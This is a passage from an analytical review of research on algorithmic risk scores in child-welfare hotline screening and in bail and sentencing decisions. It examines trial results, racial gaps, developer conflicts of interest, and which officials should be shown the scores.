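| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Intentional injury | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six types fell, which is encouraging, but none of the falls is statistically significant on its own at the usual 5 percent level. The paper's abstract highlights the 21 percent fall in injury admissions, which has a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. These numbers come from the February 2026 version, and larger figures for this trial may come from a different draft.

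Two further analyses gave stronger results, but Grimon and Mills had registered neither in advance. One covers only the 3,431 children reported during the first year. In this group the index fell by 0.062 standard deviations (p = 0.032), and several of the separate types of visit reached significance. These children's hospital records ran for longer than those of children reported later, which is a good reason to look at them separately, but researchers who choose a cut-off after seeing the data can choose one that strengthens their result. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that the subsample was unregistered and use the full sample for their other estimates. The main result is still significant without restricting the sample, but only just.

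The other analysis looks at the worst-affected 1 percent of children. This group included about 1.5 percent of the children whose screeners had no access to the scores, against 0.6 percent of those whose screeners did (p = 0.004). The difference is about 20 children, out of some 47 in the group. If it is real, it is important, because most of the children whom doctors diagnosed as maltreated were in the group. A few dozen children may therefore account for much of the main result.

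The county's records show no clear improvement. Removals did not detectably change, but the trial had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15 percent change, so this is weak evidence that they stayed the same. Repeat reports fell by 5 percent, which could easily be chance. Grimon and Mills find this result more surprising than the one for removals. They point out that repeat reports from the police, which investigators often confirm, fell by 12.5 percent, while those from schools and other educators rose by 7.6 percent. Neither change is distinguishable from zero, so we can't conclude from them why the county's records and the hospital records differ.

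The software had scored and randomized 6,852 children, and the analysis leaves out about a third of them. Most of the exclusions look harmless: 836 children whose reports did not go to a normal team, 603 with a household member already in the trial, and 251 from a pilot. The other 481 were excluded because of faults in the assignment. When several calls about a family arrived before a meeting, the software sometimes assigned the family more than once, and a coding error overwrote other children's original group. The remaining groups had similar earlier records, so a serious distortion is unlikely, but with a p-value of 0.046 even a small one could matter.

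### Different families, the same number of visits

The teams in this trial investigated about 30 percent of reports whether or not they could see scores. Having access to the scores did not lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring children either. Grimon and Mills found a slight change in how closely investigations followed the score in an earlier draft, but that change disappeared when they removed 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow group that never opened the tool.

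In both groups of families, a child with a score of 20 was about as likely to be investigated as a child with a score of 5. The researchers argue that this can be sensible, because the current allegation is often enough to decide whether to investigate. The county had also investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might add little for them.

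For harm to fall anyway, the teams must have made swaps, closing reports on children who would gain little from a visit and investigating others who would gain more. Some arithmetic shows how many swaps this would take. Suppose access changes the decision for a share d of the children, half of them in each direction, and each swap prevents B standard deviations of harm. Then:

0.05 = (d ÷ 2) × B

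If each changed decision prevented 0.46 standard deviations of harm, which is the gap between removed children and others, then teams with access to the score changed about 22 percent of their decisions. If each prevented 1 standard deviation, they changed 10 percent. If they changed only 3 percent, the rate estimated above for Douglas County, each change would have to prevent 3.3 standard deviations of harm.

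A few swaps could have had that much effect if they involved the right children. The worst-affected 1 percent of children were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the average. Across the roughly 2,340 children in the access group, the total reduction was about 117 standard deviations. A reduction of 5 standard deviations for each of 20 children would account for 100 of those 117. But the teams would have had to pick out those 20 from thousands without seeing any medical records.

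Scores plausibly changed many more decisions here than in Douglas County, because these teams saw the score before they began to deliberate. It could influence them without producing a visible reversal. The Douglas transcripts therefore don't refute the hospital result, but they are a reason to seek direct evidence that the teams chose different families than they would have without the score.

The best such evidence comes from the investigators, who found injuries on about 6 percent of the children they visited from the no-score group and 11 percent of those from the access group. The difference is roughly 27 children, and the figures come from records separate from the hospital data. The investigators were blinded to the score. They could have read it in the team's notes, but Grimon and Mills heard of no case in which one did.

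Two other results point the same way. Children whose reports the teams closed had an index 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had access to the score, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among children with scores of 16 to 20, teams without the score tended to investigate those who had fewer recent hospital visits suggesting maltreatment than the children they did not investigate. This tendency disappeared when teams had the score, but they did not clearly favor children with more such visits.

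One test that Grimon and Mills take as evidence that better choices reduced harm is weaker than it seems. They drew a thousand random groups of children and, in each group, compared the effect of access to the scores on children whose reports the teams closed with its effect on all the children. For each standard deviation of additional improvement among the closed reports, the overall improvement was 0.72 standard deviations larger. But closed reports cover at least 70 percent of the children, so a chance improvement among them automatically raises the overall improvement by about 70 percent as much. A relationship of about this size would therefore appear even if the teams had chosen no better.

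The score summarizes old records, but the researchers suggest that it could still help teams find danger it does not capture. It may have saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving them freer to think about what was new in the current report. In the written notes, the share of discussions that mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points (p = 0.059), and the share that used words about time rose by 4.3 points (p = 0.039).

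This is weak evidence that teams made better use of the current allegation. The list of time words includes "prior", "past" and "history" as well as "new", "current" and "urgent", so the rise could just mean that teams talked more about old cases. Discussions also did not become significantly shorter, so any effort saved went into other parts of the same conversation.

Grimon and Mills have somewhat better evidence about which cases benefited. Almost all the reduction in harm occurred among the 52 percent of children whose notes contained a sign of doubt, such as a question mark or the word "unclear". The benefit was also concentrated in cases that teams discussed for 15 minutes or longer. This pattern would be expected if the score mainly helped teams think through confusing files. But these children also had more hospital visits to begin with, so there was more harm to reduce.

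The swaps therefore remain the best explanation of the trial's results, and the injuries that investigators found support this explanation fairly well. How the score prompted the swaps is still mostly conjecture.

### What the score might have done alone

State law did not allow the county to let the score decide any of the trial's cases, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened. They imagined a county that investigates the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, and applied this rule to children in the no-score group. Each child's outcome depends on what the team did and what the rule would have done:

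| Team's decision | Rule's decision | Harm counted under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | The harm observed |
| Close | Close | The harm observed |
| Investigate | Close | The harm observed, as if the investigation had made no difference |
| Close | Investigate | The harm observed minus an assumed benefit, R |

The method favours the rule when the team investigated a report that the rule would have closed, because it assumes that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. When the rule would have added an investigation, nobody knows how much it would have helped, so the researchers tried a range of values for R, the amount by which it would lower the child's index. If R were 0.5, for example, an index of 1.5 would fall to 1.0. The index can't fall below the level of a child with no relevant hospital visits, which limits the gain for many children,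 since more than half had no hospital visit of any kind after the report.

For values of R below 1 standard deviation, which Grimon and Mills consider realistic, children fared better under teams with scores than they would have under the rule, which uses the score alone. For larger values, outcomes were about the same under both. Grimon and Mills conclude that screener and score together probably outperform the score alone, which would be a case of complementarity. Their assumptions favour the rule, which strengthens the argument, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The method can't show whether the score alone outperforms teams without scores, because its assumptions guarantee that result.

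The estimate also uses the same R for every child, but the researchers' explanation of the trial is that some children gain much more from a visit than others. If high-scoring children whom the county had recently investigated would gain little from another visit, the rule would do worse than estimated.

The researchers also asked whether teams should have followed the highest scores more often. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams closed, the average index was later almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in the no-score group, but only 0.1 above it in the access group. Requiring teams to investigate every child with a score of 20 might therefore have protected children whom teams without scores were missing, but it would have added little once teams could see the scores. The difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.070, so this is only a tentative argument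 against such a rule.

Haim and Vaithianathan are more favourable to the score. They report that in the western county it predicted removals within two years better than the teams' decisions did, and they suggest that agencies consider a presumption in favour of investigating high-risk reports. But the developers trained the model to predict removals, while the teams were deciding whether the current allegation called for a visit, so the comparison favours the score. Hospital visits are a fairer basis for comparison because neither the model nor the teams' decisions were meant to predict them.

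### Racial gaps in Colorado and Allegheny County

In the Colorado trial, teams that could not see the scores investigated Black children with below-median scores at a rate 60 percentage points higher than the rate for other children with similar scores. When teams could see the scores, the two rates were about the same. Across all score levels, showing teams the scores lowered the investigation rate for Black children by 13 percentage points, though this change could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers who saw a low score compared a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

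The numbers are too small to estimate from them how large such an effect would be elsewhere. Only 3.6 percent of the children were Black. Each report gets one decision and names 2.24 children on average, so the 23 children in the smallest subgroup may represent only about ten decisions. Changing two of those decisions would move the investigation rate by about 20 percentage points. The county also had no race recorded for 29 percent of the children.

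When screeners did not have the score, harm indexes were higher for Black children, Hispanic children, low-income children and girls than for other children. Access to the score also reduced these gaps by an estimated 50 to 80 percent, but none of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Grimon and Mills had reported a highly significant result for the four groups together in earlier drafts, but withdrew it after tracing it to a mishandled command in their statistics software.

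The researchers also applied their score-alone rule to these groups. Following it would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without scores did. They found no sign that these extra visits would have reduced harm further than the teams with scores did. In this county, at least, letting the score decide would probably have increased the burden on those families without making their children safer.

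Two studies compare Allegheny County before and after it introduced its tool in 2016. The first is an impact evaluation by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, which the county published in 2019. The later study, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, by Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, examines the gaps between Black and white children. Grimon and Mills report that both studies found smaller racial gaps after the launch, but less clear effects on children's welfare. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, the later study found that the gaps narrowed in screening decisions, case openings and removals.

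The Allegheny results agree with those from Colorado, but they come from a comparison over time, which is weaker evidence than random assignment. Anything else that changed in the county's practice or mix of reports around 2016 could have affected the gaps. The county also attached a default to its highest scores, and its software sometimes displayed wrong scores, so the studies measure the combined effect of all this, not just the effect of seeing an accurate score. A smaller gap in investigations also doesn't show who benefited, because it can come from fewer visits to Black families or more visits to white ones.

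Evidence from agencies that use scores after a report has been screened in is less reassuring about poor families. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a comparison of counties within one state, which found that investigations of poorer families rose in some counties while gaps narrowed in others. They also cite a study of 121 counties that found smaller racial gaps but possibly more interventions with low-income families. An agency that checks only for racial gaps could miss a growing burden on poor families.

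### Who built the tools and who tested them

Much of this research comes from people with ties to the developers. Vaithianathan, whose group built the tools, co-wrote both the western county study, which Stanford Law School partly funded, and the later Allegheny study. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool they tested, and a Princeton University health centre funded their trial. But the trial belongs to a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead, and the developers' centre supplied the scores and carried out the random assignment, in which the coding error occurred. Eiermann and colleagues did not help develop Douglas County's tool.

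The most favourable result comes from a trial that depended on the developers, while the two reversals in Douglas County come from researchers who had no part in building the tool. This is a reason for an independent team to repeat the hospital study, but it does not show that the developers' involvement produced the favourable result. Haim and Vaithianathan reported only modest effects, even though one of them leads the group that builds these tools.

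## What happened when judges were given scores

Judges in Virginia and in Travis County, Texas, changed their decisions after courts introduced risk scores. Kentucky's judges, who already had scores, changed theirs when a 2011 law required them to consider the scores and added recommendations. In all three places the change weakened with time. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, only randomly chosen cases came with a score. Judges agreed with the score's recommendation slightly more often when they could see it, but there was no sign that their decisions became more accurate. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

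A hotline screening team discusses a report until it agrees, but a judge decides alone, often within minutes. The judge can hear argument from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, who each have a reason to raise facts that the score leaves out. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, reporters and election opponents can trace the release to that judge, whereas nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

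Many courts give judges a recommendation, such as release without bail, along with the score. Choosing which scores lead to which recommendation is a policy decision, since two counties could use the same predictions and recommend different things.

### Kentucky's recommendation

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Under the formula in force from March 2011 to July 2013, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 meant moderate risk and 14 to 24 meant high risk. At first judges could see the risk level but received no advice on how to use it. In June 2011 a new law required them to consider it and recommended that they not set money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Money bail is a sum that a defendant must post to leave jail.

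Megan Stevenson, a law professor, measured the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). According to The Intercept (2020), she found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and by more among those with low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

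Judges may not have been the only cause of the decline. The 2011 formula went out of use in July 2013, midway through the period. Criminal Legal News also reports that later changes in the law gave judges more room to ignore recommendations, and that nobody oversaw how judges used them.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Most judges already had the prediction before June 2011, and its formula did not change that month. If judges treat a score only as information, adding a recommendation derived from the same score should not change their decisions. But if following the recommendation also lets them share the blame for a bad outcome, they should set money bail less often for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

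Albright first compared the change in lenient decisions among low-risk and moderate-risk cases with the change among high-risk cases, which received no lenient recommendation. By this comparison, lenient decisions rose by 50 percent. Albright then used only cases near the boundary between 13 and 14 points and measured how much the gap between the two sides grew after the law. Lenient decisions there rose by around 40 percent. Both increases are relative. If 40 percent of defendants had received lenient bail before (an invented figure), a 40 percent increase would bring the share to 56 percent.

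Part of that increase could still come from the prediction, because the law also required judges to look at a risk level that some had been ignoring. To estimate how often they had ignored it, Albright examined the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation stays the same. Comparing the jump there before and after the law implied that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the high-risk boundary. Multiplying the 40 percent estimate by 0.8 gives 32 percent, close to the bottom of that range.

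More direct evidence comes from defendants for whom the score gave judges almost no new information. They faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors (no missed court dates, pending cases or convictions), so any judge could see they were low risk. Yet lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points.

All of these estimates except the one for the low-to-moderate boundary use high-risk cases as the comparison group. If the law also led judges to treat a high-risk label as a suggestion to set money bail, the gap would have widened partly because judges set money bail more often in high-risk cases, and the estimates would overstate the effect of the lenient recommendation. The baseline period is also short, at about three months if it begins with the March 2011 formula.

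Other evidence supports the basic result. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who used arithmetic mistakes in applying sentencing guidelines and found that wrongly high or low recommendations changed sentences. Albright also cites David Hausman's 2024 study of immigration detention, in which releases fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations. But the agency changed its predictions at the same time, so the fall could have come from either change.

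Kentucky judges were more likely to reject a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black, according to a 2019 study described in Criminal Legal News. The article quotes Stevenson's explanation that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black defendants. It names her as the study's author, but the study appears to be an earlier paper by Albright, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. Judges must decide for themselves what a middling label means, as the Douglas County teams did with middling scores.

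### Two months in Texas

Travis County, which includes Austin, introduced its risk assessment policy overnight. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) compared cases just before and just after the change, using a regression discontinuity with the date as the threshold. Judges granted 6.5 percent more bonds that required no money, and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent. Neither effect lasted beyond two months.

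The initial jump is more certain than the decline. Defendants arrested a week apart are probably much alike, so a sudden change is hard to explain without the policy, unless the court changed something else on the same day. Over the following weeks, crime, staffing and jail crowding can all change, and a comparison by date can't separate their effects from judges losing interest. Whatever the cause, a county that evaluated such a policy after six weeks would have reported a success, although the effect was gone by the tenth week.

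### Virginia's sentencing score

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003. The score identified people convicted of felonies who seemed unlikely to reoffend, so that judges could divert them from prison. The legislature wanted to imprison fewer low-risk people.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores. Their 2019 draft reports that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. These changes offset each other, and the published paper reports no detectable fall in incarceration or gain in public safety. The draft also reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

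Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the results as showing that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted judges' departures from the recommendations. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants received longer ones, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take as a possible sign of bias. In an abstract for Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), Stevenson reported racial disparities both in the score and in how judges applied it.

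Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but slightly more would have reoffended. The simulation assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned the more dangerous people at each score, following the recommendations would have led to more new crimes than the simulation estimated.

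Virginia's judges may also have had too few alternatives to jail. Garrett and Monahan (2020) surveyed them for *Judging Risk*, which discusses a "treatment-resource hypothesis". However good the score, a judge who agrees that a defendant is low risk may still choose jail if no treatment programme or other alternative is available nearby.

### The Dane County trial

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the Dane County study the first randomised field trial of risk scores in judges' decisions. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American pretrial score that draws on criminal history and age. It gives each defendant a six-level score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula combines these with local considerations to recommend that the judge either require cash bail or accept a signature bond,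 which releases the defendant without a deposit.

The researchers randomly chose which cases came with the assessment. In the first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues found little overall effect on judges' decisions. They saw some signs that the assessment made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. The assessment did not substantially change racial differences in decisions.

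Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reanalysed 1,891 first-arrest cases and published the counts behind these percentages:

| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge set cash bail when the recommendation was cash bail | 43% | 52% |
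| Judge set cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 76 percent of cases when they had seen it and in 70 percent when they had not. Access to the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so most of the 76 percent agreement is not evidence of reliance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, but that is the rate for cases in which the judge had not seen them.

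The last row of the table combines two opposite changes. Showing judges a recommendation for cash bail raised the use of cash bail by about 8 points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1 to 16). Showing them a recommendation for a signature bond lowered it by about 3 points, though this change could be due to chance.

To learn whether the changed decisions were better ones, the researchers had to deal with selective labels, since they couldn't see what people given cash bail would have done under a signature bond. The lottery offers a way round this. Take an invented trial with 1,000 people in each group:

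| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 180 | 165 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 570 | 575 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

The first row counts one kind of mistake, and it falls by 15. The other kind is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can count these people directly, but because of the lottery, both groups contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If five more of them receive a signature bond when the score is shown, five fewer must be receiving needless cash bail. The total number of mistakes therefore falls by 20:

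change in mistakes = (165 − 180) − (575 − 570) = −20

The method requires that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, a judge told a defendant about a high score and the warning changed the defendant's behaviour.

In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake. The judges were also no better at choosing when to reject the recommendation. A 2024 draft by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives similar results for missed court dates and new violent crime.

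The trial can rule out a large improvement but not a small one. With about 945 cases in each group, an outcome that affects 25 percent of people has to become five or six points more or less common before a simple comparison is likely to detect the change. The recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 points. If it changed no other decisions, the trial might have missed the gain even if every change had corrected a mistake. The researchers describe their estimates as relatively precise, and adjusting for the facts of each case makes them more precise, but they caution that the data are interim and cover around 40 percent of the enrolled cases.

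Judges made the decision in every case in the trial, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well the algorithm would have done alone. For cases in which the judge set cash bail but the algorithm recommended a signature bond, they computed the result twice, assuming first that release would have gone as well as possible and then as badly as possible. Under both assumptions, always following the recommendation would have resulted in more needless cash bail than the judges' decisions did.

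Whether that makes the algorithm worse depends on how a court weighs the two mistakes. For new crimes, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that judges alone are clearly preferable if a needless cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. In the 2024 draft, the corresponding ratios are 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crime.

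This result concerns Dane County's recommendations, which combine a prediction with a policy choice. The formula recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, and the judges set it in about 25 percent. Some of the needless cash bail therefore comes from the threshold the county chose. A higher threshold would have reduced it without changing the predictions, but more releases would have been followed by new crimes. The researchers ran the same test on Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it was also harsher than the judges. They gave it only the assessment's inputs, so the comparison is weak evidence of what newer models could do with a full case file.

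Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best rule for when to show a judge the recommendation. The best one they found would show it only when the violence flag was on and both other scores were fairly high. This would reduce mistakes by only about one percentage point, so even choosing carefully when to show the recommendation would help little in this court.

Only this trial and the Colorado hotline trial are similar enough in design to compare. Officials in both intervened about equally often whether or not they saw the score. Bail decisions in Dane County moved towards the recommendation when judges could see it, but investigations in Colorado did not follow the score any more closely when teams could see it. Dane County's judges saw explicit advice, while the Colorado teams saw only a number. That fits Albright's finding, but courts and hotlines differ in too many other ways to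 prove that the advice made the difference. The trials also measured different outcomes. Colorado's benefit appeared in hospital records and may have come from a few dozen children, and a benefit concentrated in so few people would be very hard to find among 1,891 bail cases.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

Some judges may use their discretion well even when the average result is poor. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied overrides by 62 bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). The court assigned cases at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The researchers could therefore use the more lenient judges' cases to estimate how defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

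"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than picking defendants at random. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it.

To see what set the better judges apart, the researchers collected case-report details that the algorithm didn't use, including aggravating circumstances, home addresses and a pretrial officer's recommendation. These details helped predict the better judges' decisions but not those of the others. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although it was a weak predictor of whether a defendant would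 miss court or be arrested again.

The description of what good judges do is based on only about six people, ten percent of the 62 judges. The finding that most overrides added nothing has a broader basis. It seems to contradict the Dane County result, where judges did better than the algorithm, but the two studies tested different tools in different courts. The Dane County comparison also penalises the algorithm for a harsh threshold, while a study of individual overrides is more a test of whether judges spot the exceptions.

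### Why the effects were weak or short-lived

A judge might depart from a risk score to pursue an aim other than preventing future crime. The best evidence for this comes from Virginia, where judges at sentencing must also consider punishment and deterrence. They were more lenient with some defendants depending on age, work and marriage. A judge who thinks young people are less blameworthy will depart from a score that is higher for young people, without misjudging the risk. Stevenson and Doleac also interpret the departures as signs that judges had other aims.

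Judges' other aims explain less about bail decisions. In the court that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allowed judges to consider only facts that bear on missed court dates and new arrests, and most overrides still did no better than chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe similar evidence from a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Judges in that study released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. If strict and lenient judges had ranked defendants' risk as the algorithm did, both would have jailed the riskiest defendants first. The stricter judges instead jailed additional people from across the range of risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge and released high-risk people accused of something minor.

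Judges may also ignore a score because they have private information. If that were the main reason, their overrides would usually beat the algorithm. In the override study, this was true for about one judge in ten, and in Dane County, judges were no better at rejecting recommendations after they had seen them. Judges clearly have facts that the score lacks, but most seem to mix the useful facts with vivid but uninformative ones, such as the out-of-state address.

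To test whether judges fear blame, researchers need a situation in which the blame changes but the information does not. Albright's defendants with no risk factors come close, because the recommendation gave judges no new information but still changed their decisions. Elections offer another test, since a defendant's risk doesn't depend on the date of the vote. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of competitive partisan elections, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and missed court dates and new arrests barely changed.

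The election result shows that judges respond to public pressure, but it doesn't prove that they relied on the algorithm. A judge who becomes harsher before an election will match more "detain" recommendations even without reading them. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025), judges in four large American courts described using scores strategically when they faced competing pressures.

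Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that judges do not over-rely on scores and that the declining use in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias. The decline is evidence against the idea that judges gradually let the tool replace their own judgement. But Kentucky's judges changed their decisions because of advice that contained no new information, and some judges can defer heavily even when average reliance is low. In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that judges differed widely in how often they followed recommendations.

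The review's "modest" verdict also needs care. It cites an analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), in which courts and agencies that adopted risk tools had 37 percent lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63). If 40 percent of people had gone to jail before, that would reduce the share to about 30 percent, which is more than a modest change. The estimate is uncertain, however, because Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

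None of these explanations easily accounts for effects that start strong and then fade. If judges had other aims or better information, they should have resisted from the first day. Fear of blame fits the strong start, and the effect might have faded if judges found that a recommendation gave them little protection, or that nobody noticed when they ignored it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a study of judges who resisted a risk tool, stresses the influence of the organisation around the judge, and Kentucky's lack of oversight is consistent with this. But these studies did not vary how closely a court watched its judges, so the explanation is still a guess.

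## Choosing which officials see the score

A single report can go to a call screener, a screening team, a supervisor, an investigator, a quality reviewer, an agency lawyer and a judge. An agency that uses a risk score has to decide which of them will see it, and agencies have chosen differently. Allegheny County shows its score only to call screeners and their supervisors. Los Angeles County built a tool for the supervisors of open investigations, and hundreds of other counties have used scores during investigations.

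No study appears to have randomised which official sees the score. The trials in Colorado, in Dane County and in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, randomised only whether a score was available. Evidence about different officials therefore comes from different places that used different tools, and an agency has to combine it with reasoning about what each official decides.

In an ethical review published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill recommend giving the Allegheny tool's scores only to people who are trained to use them and need them to protect children. They were concerned about stigma, and wanted staff taught not to treat people with high scores as though they had already harmed a child or suffered harm. Their recommendation is a sensible starting rule, and under it the agency should be able to name the decision that each person will make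 better by seeing the score.

### Screeners and screening teams

The hotline screener has the strongest claim to see the score, because the developers built it for the screener's decision. The screener also has the private information that the score lacks and can sometimes get more. A high score might prompt the screener to call back the teacher who made the report and ask about an older sibling. Allegheny screeners have time for this, since a typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes to process, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). The county requires screeners and their supervisors to generate the score before they settle on a decision.

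The main argument against showing the score to the screener is that a vague remark may seem more serious after a score of 19 than after a 3. The supervisor's review is meant to catch such mistakes, but it works less well if the supervisor has seen the same score. Suppose a screener and a supervisor each overlook one dangerous report in five. If their errors are independent, they both overlook only one in 25. But if both defer to a score that ranks the child in a dangerous report as low risk, both will overlook that report.

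Allegheny County accepts this risk and shows the score to both screeners and supervisors. When it introduced the tool, it also gave screeners a larger part in the decision. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that screeners used to mainly gather information for the supervisor, but now recommend a decision that the supervisor approves or changes.

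In the Colorado counties, everyone in the meeting learns the score at once. Five people are more likely than one to notice that a high score comes from an old case involving a parent who has since left the home. But if the supervisor reads out the number, junior members may keep quiet about their doubts, and the agency loses the independent opinions it convened the team to get. Using a team also means more people know the score. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry describes the team members as child welfare caseworkers, so a county that wants to blind its investigators has to make sure nobody from the meeting later investigates the family.

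### Supervisors and the Northampton trial

Northampton County shows the score to the supervisor but not to the first screener. If the screener wants to close a report, a supervisor has to approve, and the supervisor runs the file through the tool. When the score is between 1 and 8, the supervisor can drop the report without reading it. LehighValleyNews.com described this routine in *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports*, after county officials demonstrated the software to a council committee.

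This keeps the screener's judgement independent of the score. It also means the score can lead to more investigations but can't prevent any, because supervisors run the tool only on reports that a screener wanted to close.

The county's director of human services called this use "quality assurance", but that term is too generous for low-scoring files, where the score replaces the second reader. If a hurried screener misjudges a serious allegation against a family with little history, the file may get a low score and nobody will look at it again, unless the model gives enough weight to the allegation itself. It would be safer for supervisors to read a random sample of the low-scoring files, so that the county could learn how often screeners close one by mistake.

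In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report on a later randomised trial in the county. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months, and supervisors received the score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial gaps.

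It is less clear who else could see the score. Baron and colleagues' abstract mentions only supervisors, whose job it describes as deciding "which cases need closer scrutiny", and doesn't mention whether investigators were blinded. According to the news report, front-line screeners couldn't see the score at the time of the demonstration, but the report doesn't make clear whether the "trial run" then under way was the same trial. In 2021 the developers expected to train both intake workers and supervisors, according to *CSDA contracted to build decision aid tool for Northampton County, PA* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2021). A handout by the advocacy group Safe and Stable Futures describes the tool as helping "supervisors and caseworkers". The trial is therefore good evidence about giving scores to supervisors, but it can't show that giving them to supervisors is better than giving them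 to screeners, or that the benefit depended on withholding them from anyone else.

Who sees the score can also affect how accurate the model appears. Northampton's model predicts whether a child will enter out-of-home care within a year. When supervisors could see the predictions, more of the highest-risk children entered care. The model would therefore appear more accurate in those cases than in cases where supervisors could not see the predictions, because the score had helped cause the placements it predicted. To measure accuracy fairly, the county would have to use the cases where supervisors could not see the predictions.

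This problem is less likely to affect the fall in later reports, since teachers and neighbours don't see scores. The placements could still explain some of the fall, because neighbours have less to report about a child who has left home. The Colorado trial, in which investigators did not see the score, detected no change in removals. Northampton's supervisors may have had more influence over what happened after the screening decision. But the counties also differ in their laws, models and staff, and the Colorado trial could have missed a moderate change.

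### Why agencies withhold the score from investigators

Since at least 2018, Allegheny County has barred investigators and courts from opening the score once a report goes forward. The county restated the rule in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) and extended it to every caseworker.

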